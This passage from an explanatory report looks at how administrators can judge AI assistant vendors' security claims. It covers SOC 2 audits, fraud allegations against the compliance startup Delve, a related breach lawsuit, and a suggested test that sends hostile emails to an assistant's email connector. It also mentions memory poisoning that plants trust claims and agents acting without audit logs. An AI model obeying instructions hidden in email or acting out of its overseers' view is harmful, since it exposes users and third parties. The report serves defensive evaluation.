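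If something looks wrong, the reviewer may choose several examinations, often about five, led by different partners. The reviewer then compares the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes or tests are warning signs. If the work falls short of professional standards, the reviewer will probably classify it as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality system or have outsiders review completed examinations. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on June 1 and is also considering a quality badge for firms that do SOC work.

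These checks should make it riskier for firms to sign copied reports. They won't help the administrator with the email connector much, because a reviewer checks whether the accountant properly tested the controls management listed, not whether management should have listed one for prompt injection.

The administrator can still learn something by asking, as Linton suggests, whether a finished report is specific to the system, whether the controls match the risks, and whether the tests suit the controls. For ChatGPT, that would mean checking whether OpenAI's system description covers connectors. If the controls include approval prompts, the administrator should check how the accountant tested them. The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on inquiry, which means taking the client's word. If the accountant only asked OpenAI's staff whether the prompts appear,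 the report adds little to the whitepaper.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a startup founded in 2023 to help companies get SOC 2 reports and similar credentials quickly. In March 2026, the pseudonymous author DeepDelver accused it of faking them. DeepDelver (2026) claims in *Delve* that the company wrote auditors' conclusions itself, gave clients invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and used accounting firms that signed whatever it sent. Delve denies the allegations.

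DeepDelver, whose employer was a Delve client, bases much of the case on a leak. In December 2025, a few hundred clients received an anonymous email saying that a Delve spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public. Delve's chief executive confirmed that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports. He called the email's other claims false and told clients that their audit reports were valid. DeepDelver then searched the text of the leaked files.

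| What DeepDelver says the files contained | How many |
|---|---|
| The same passage about security software on employees' devices | 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| The same ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| The same test procedures and conclusions | All 259 Type II reports |

The shared descriptions are fairly weak evidence of fraud, because companies that use the same software often start from the same template. The shared test conclusions are harder to explain, because they imply that none of the 259 companies reported a security incident, made a significant change in key staff or lost a customer during the examination. One control required companies to have cyber insurance. In every report, the conclusion was that this control couldn't be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, even though an accountant can check whether a company has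 insurance without an incident.

DeepDelver also describes drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its business. If that is accurate, somebody wrote the verdict before anyone could have examined the company. But an accountant could have replaced the draft text before signing, so the leaked files don't by themselves prove what was in every final report.

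According to DeepDelver, Delve also let clients publish a pre-filled trust page before they had done any security work. The page for the author's company listed data recovery drills and a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company had done neither, the author writes, but the page helped it win customers. No accountant vouches for a trust center as a whole, so a false claim could appear on such a page even if the audit behind it was honest.

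Delve published a rebuttal on March 20, summarized in Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*. The company argued that overlap between reports is normal because many platforms use a fixed set of controls based on common standards. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms. The rebuttal explains the shared descriptions better than the shared test conclusions. In a video on April 3, the founders said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. They called the affair "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

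Some clients left or ordered new checks. Wispr Flow, a software company, reviewed its own security after the accusations and found gaps between its policies and its practices, Sherry reports. An admission from a named company is more useful than anonymous criticism, but it doesn't establish that Delve fabricated anything. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

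### What courts and officials have found

No court ruling, criminal charge or regulator's finding on the allegations appears to have followed by early December 2026. A lawsuit arose from a data breach at another company. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed the breach in the spring. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, which is widely used open-source software.

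LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve. According to the compliance website ComplianceHub, two plaintiffs therefore named Delve as a defendant, along with Mercor and LiteLLM's maker, in an amended complaint filed in a Texas federal court on April 5. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. DeepDelver counted the same number of SOC 2 reports, so the complaint probably relies on the same leak and shouldn't count as a second source. ComplianceHub notes that the claims are unproven and that no defendant has been found liable.

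Even a flawless SOC 2 examination might not have prevented the breach. The attackers obtained the credentials used to publish LiteLLM, and their two malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes. An examination could have covered how the company protected those credentials, but a sound control can still fail.

The case isn't evidence that anything is wrong with the audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Mercor was a supplier to AI developers and wasn't a Delve customer. The administrator can also check which accounting firm examined a large vendor, because the firm signs the SOC 2 opinion.

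IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. ComplianceHub advises buyers to ask for the full report instead of trusting a badge, to verify the auditor's credentials, and to be suspicious of several certifications bought together for under $15,000 and finished in under 60 days. But buyers usually can't see what a vendor paid. DeepDelver writes that Delve cut its price for the author's company to $6,000, with ISO 27001 included. That company's customers would have had no obvious way of knowing this.

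The same commercial pressures could affect audits of AI behavior. Bramwell reported that the AICPA is developing an AI certification with AIUC. If buyers start to demand it as routinely as they demand SOC 2 reports, someone will probably offer it quickly and cheaply.

### Who may read what

The Delve allegations also show how keeping audit reports confidential can hide problems with them. Each client had its own report and no reason to see anyone else's, so if hundreds of reports were nearly identical, nobody outside Delve and its auditors could easily have noticed until the files leaked. Peer reviewers can compare different clients' reports, but only those from the audit firms they review.

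OpenAI's and Anthropic's portals also restrict audit reports to signed-in users or to business customers who ask. These rules suit a company that is about to buy, but they are much less useful to an academic or journalist who only wants to compare vendors. Even a researcher who obtained a report under a confidentiality agreement might not be able to publish its contents. Staufer and colleagues used only public information for the AI Agent Index, so they could record that a vendor claimed to have a SOC 2 report but couldn't draw on restricted findings inside it.

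One reason to restrict SOC 2 reports is that they describe a company's defenses in detail. Some of the leaked Delve drafts contained confidential diagrams of clients' systems. But a vendor could publish the report's scope, the accountant's name and any exceptions the accountant found without publishing a diagram.

Anyone can read a system card, but the developer decides what goes into it. Outside testers such as Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute reduce this problem, but the developer still chooses which of their results to publish, so readers can't tell whether it left out a worse result from another tester.

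Publication at least lets readers catch some problems. Anyone can compare GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on OpenAI's connector test with Gray Swan's much worse result for the same model. A reader who wanted to compare two vendors' SOC 2 reports would need permission from both vendors.

An independent audit therefore gives better evidence only on the questions the auditor examined. If an administrator wants to know whether OpenAI restricted its own staff's access to customer data for a whole year, a Type II report from a careful accountant is much stronger evidence than anything OpenAI writes about itself. But a system card written by OpenAI that reports how often a hostile email gets ChatGPT to do something harmful is better evidence on that question than an independent report that gives no number.

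### What administrators can check for themselves

An administrator can also run a small test without relying on the accountant or the developer. For example, the administrator could set up a dummy mailbox with invented invoices, send it 20 emails containing hidden instructions, and have ChatGPT summarize the mail under the same settings employees will use. OpenAI's logs record ChatGPT's calls to the connector, so the administrator could check them for searches or messages that nobody requested.

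If none of the 20 attacks worked, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 14 percent. An amateur's attacks would also be weaker than Gray Swan's. So the test can reveal a serious weakness but can't show that the connector is safe. Unlike any system card, though, it covers the company's own combination of connector, permissions and approval settings.

How much an administrator can learn this way depends on what the vendor logs. OpenAI's logs may not cover every connector, and memory leaves fewer records. Copilot doesn't log memory actions, so if an administrator found a stored claim that one supplier is especially trustworthy, they couldn't easily tell whether an employee typed it or a "Summarize with AI" button planted it.

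Gaps in logging matter more when an agent does long tasks with little supervision. A company considering Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, should ask which of Cowork's actions appear in the Compliance API, the interface that gives large customers records of how their staff use Claude. Records of ordinary chats wouldn't help much if Cowork had moved or deleted files without leaving an entry. The company can easily check the answer by having Cowork edit a harmless file with an unusual name and then searching the records for that name.

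### Personal users and people outside the contract

A person who connects a private Gmail account to ChatGPT has no administrator to read the SOC 2 report or write a rule about email recipients. Personal users can turn on Lockdown Mode and review their saved memories, but they have to think of it themselves. System cards are probably the most detailed safety evidence available to them, though few people will read one before connecting their email.

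The people who write to that Gmail account have even less protection. A friend who writes about an illness, or a supplier who quotes a confidential price, doesn't know whether an assistant will read the message or store the details in its memory. Neither of them has agreed to the vendor's terms, and neither can change the account's settings.

The Mercor lawsuits show how people in a similar position can be harmed. One proposed class includes more than 40,000 people, many of whom had worked for Mercor as contractors and given it personal details such as Social Security numbers. They had no reason to ask who had certified LiteLLM, and few could have judged the certificate. According to ComplianceHub, the Texas plaintiffs also allege that Mercor's monitoring software took screenshots of contractors' screens and captured other people's private emails and legal correspondence. If so, those people's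 information was exposed through a company they may never have dealt with.

The Texas plaintiffs want to hold Delve responsible even though Mercor wasn't its customer. If the court accepts their argument, outsiders may have some recourse against a firm that helps produce a false certificate. But if the certificate was accurate and didn't cover attacks by email, the ruling wouldn't help a supplier whose prices leaked because an assistant followed instructions in a hostile email. Before sending the prices, the supplier could ask whether the customer's assistant reads incoming mail and what it stores in memory, but the customer may have only the vendor's help pages to consult.
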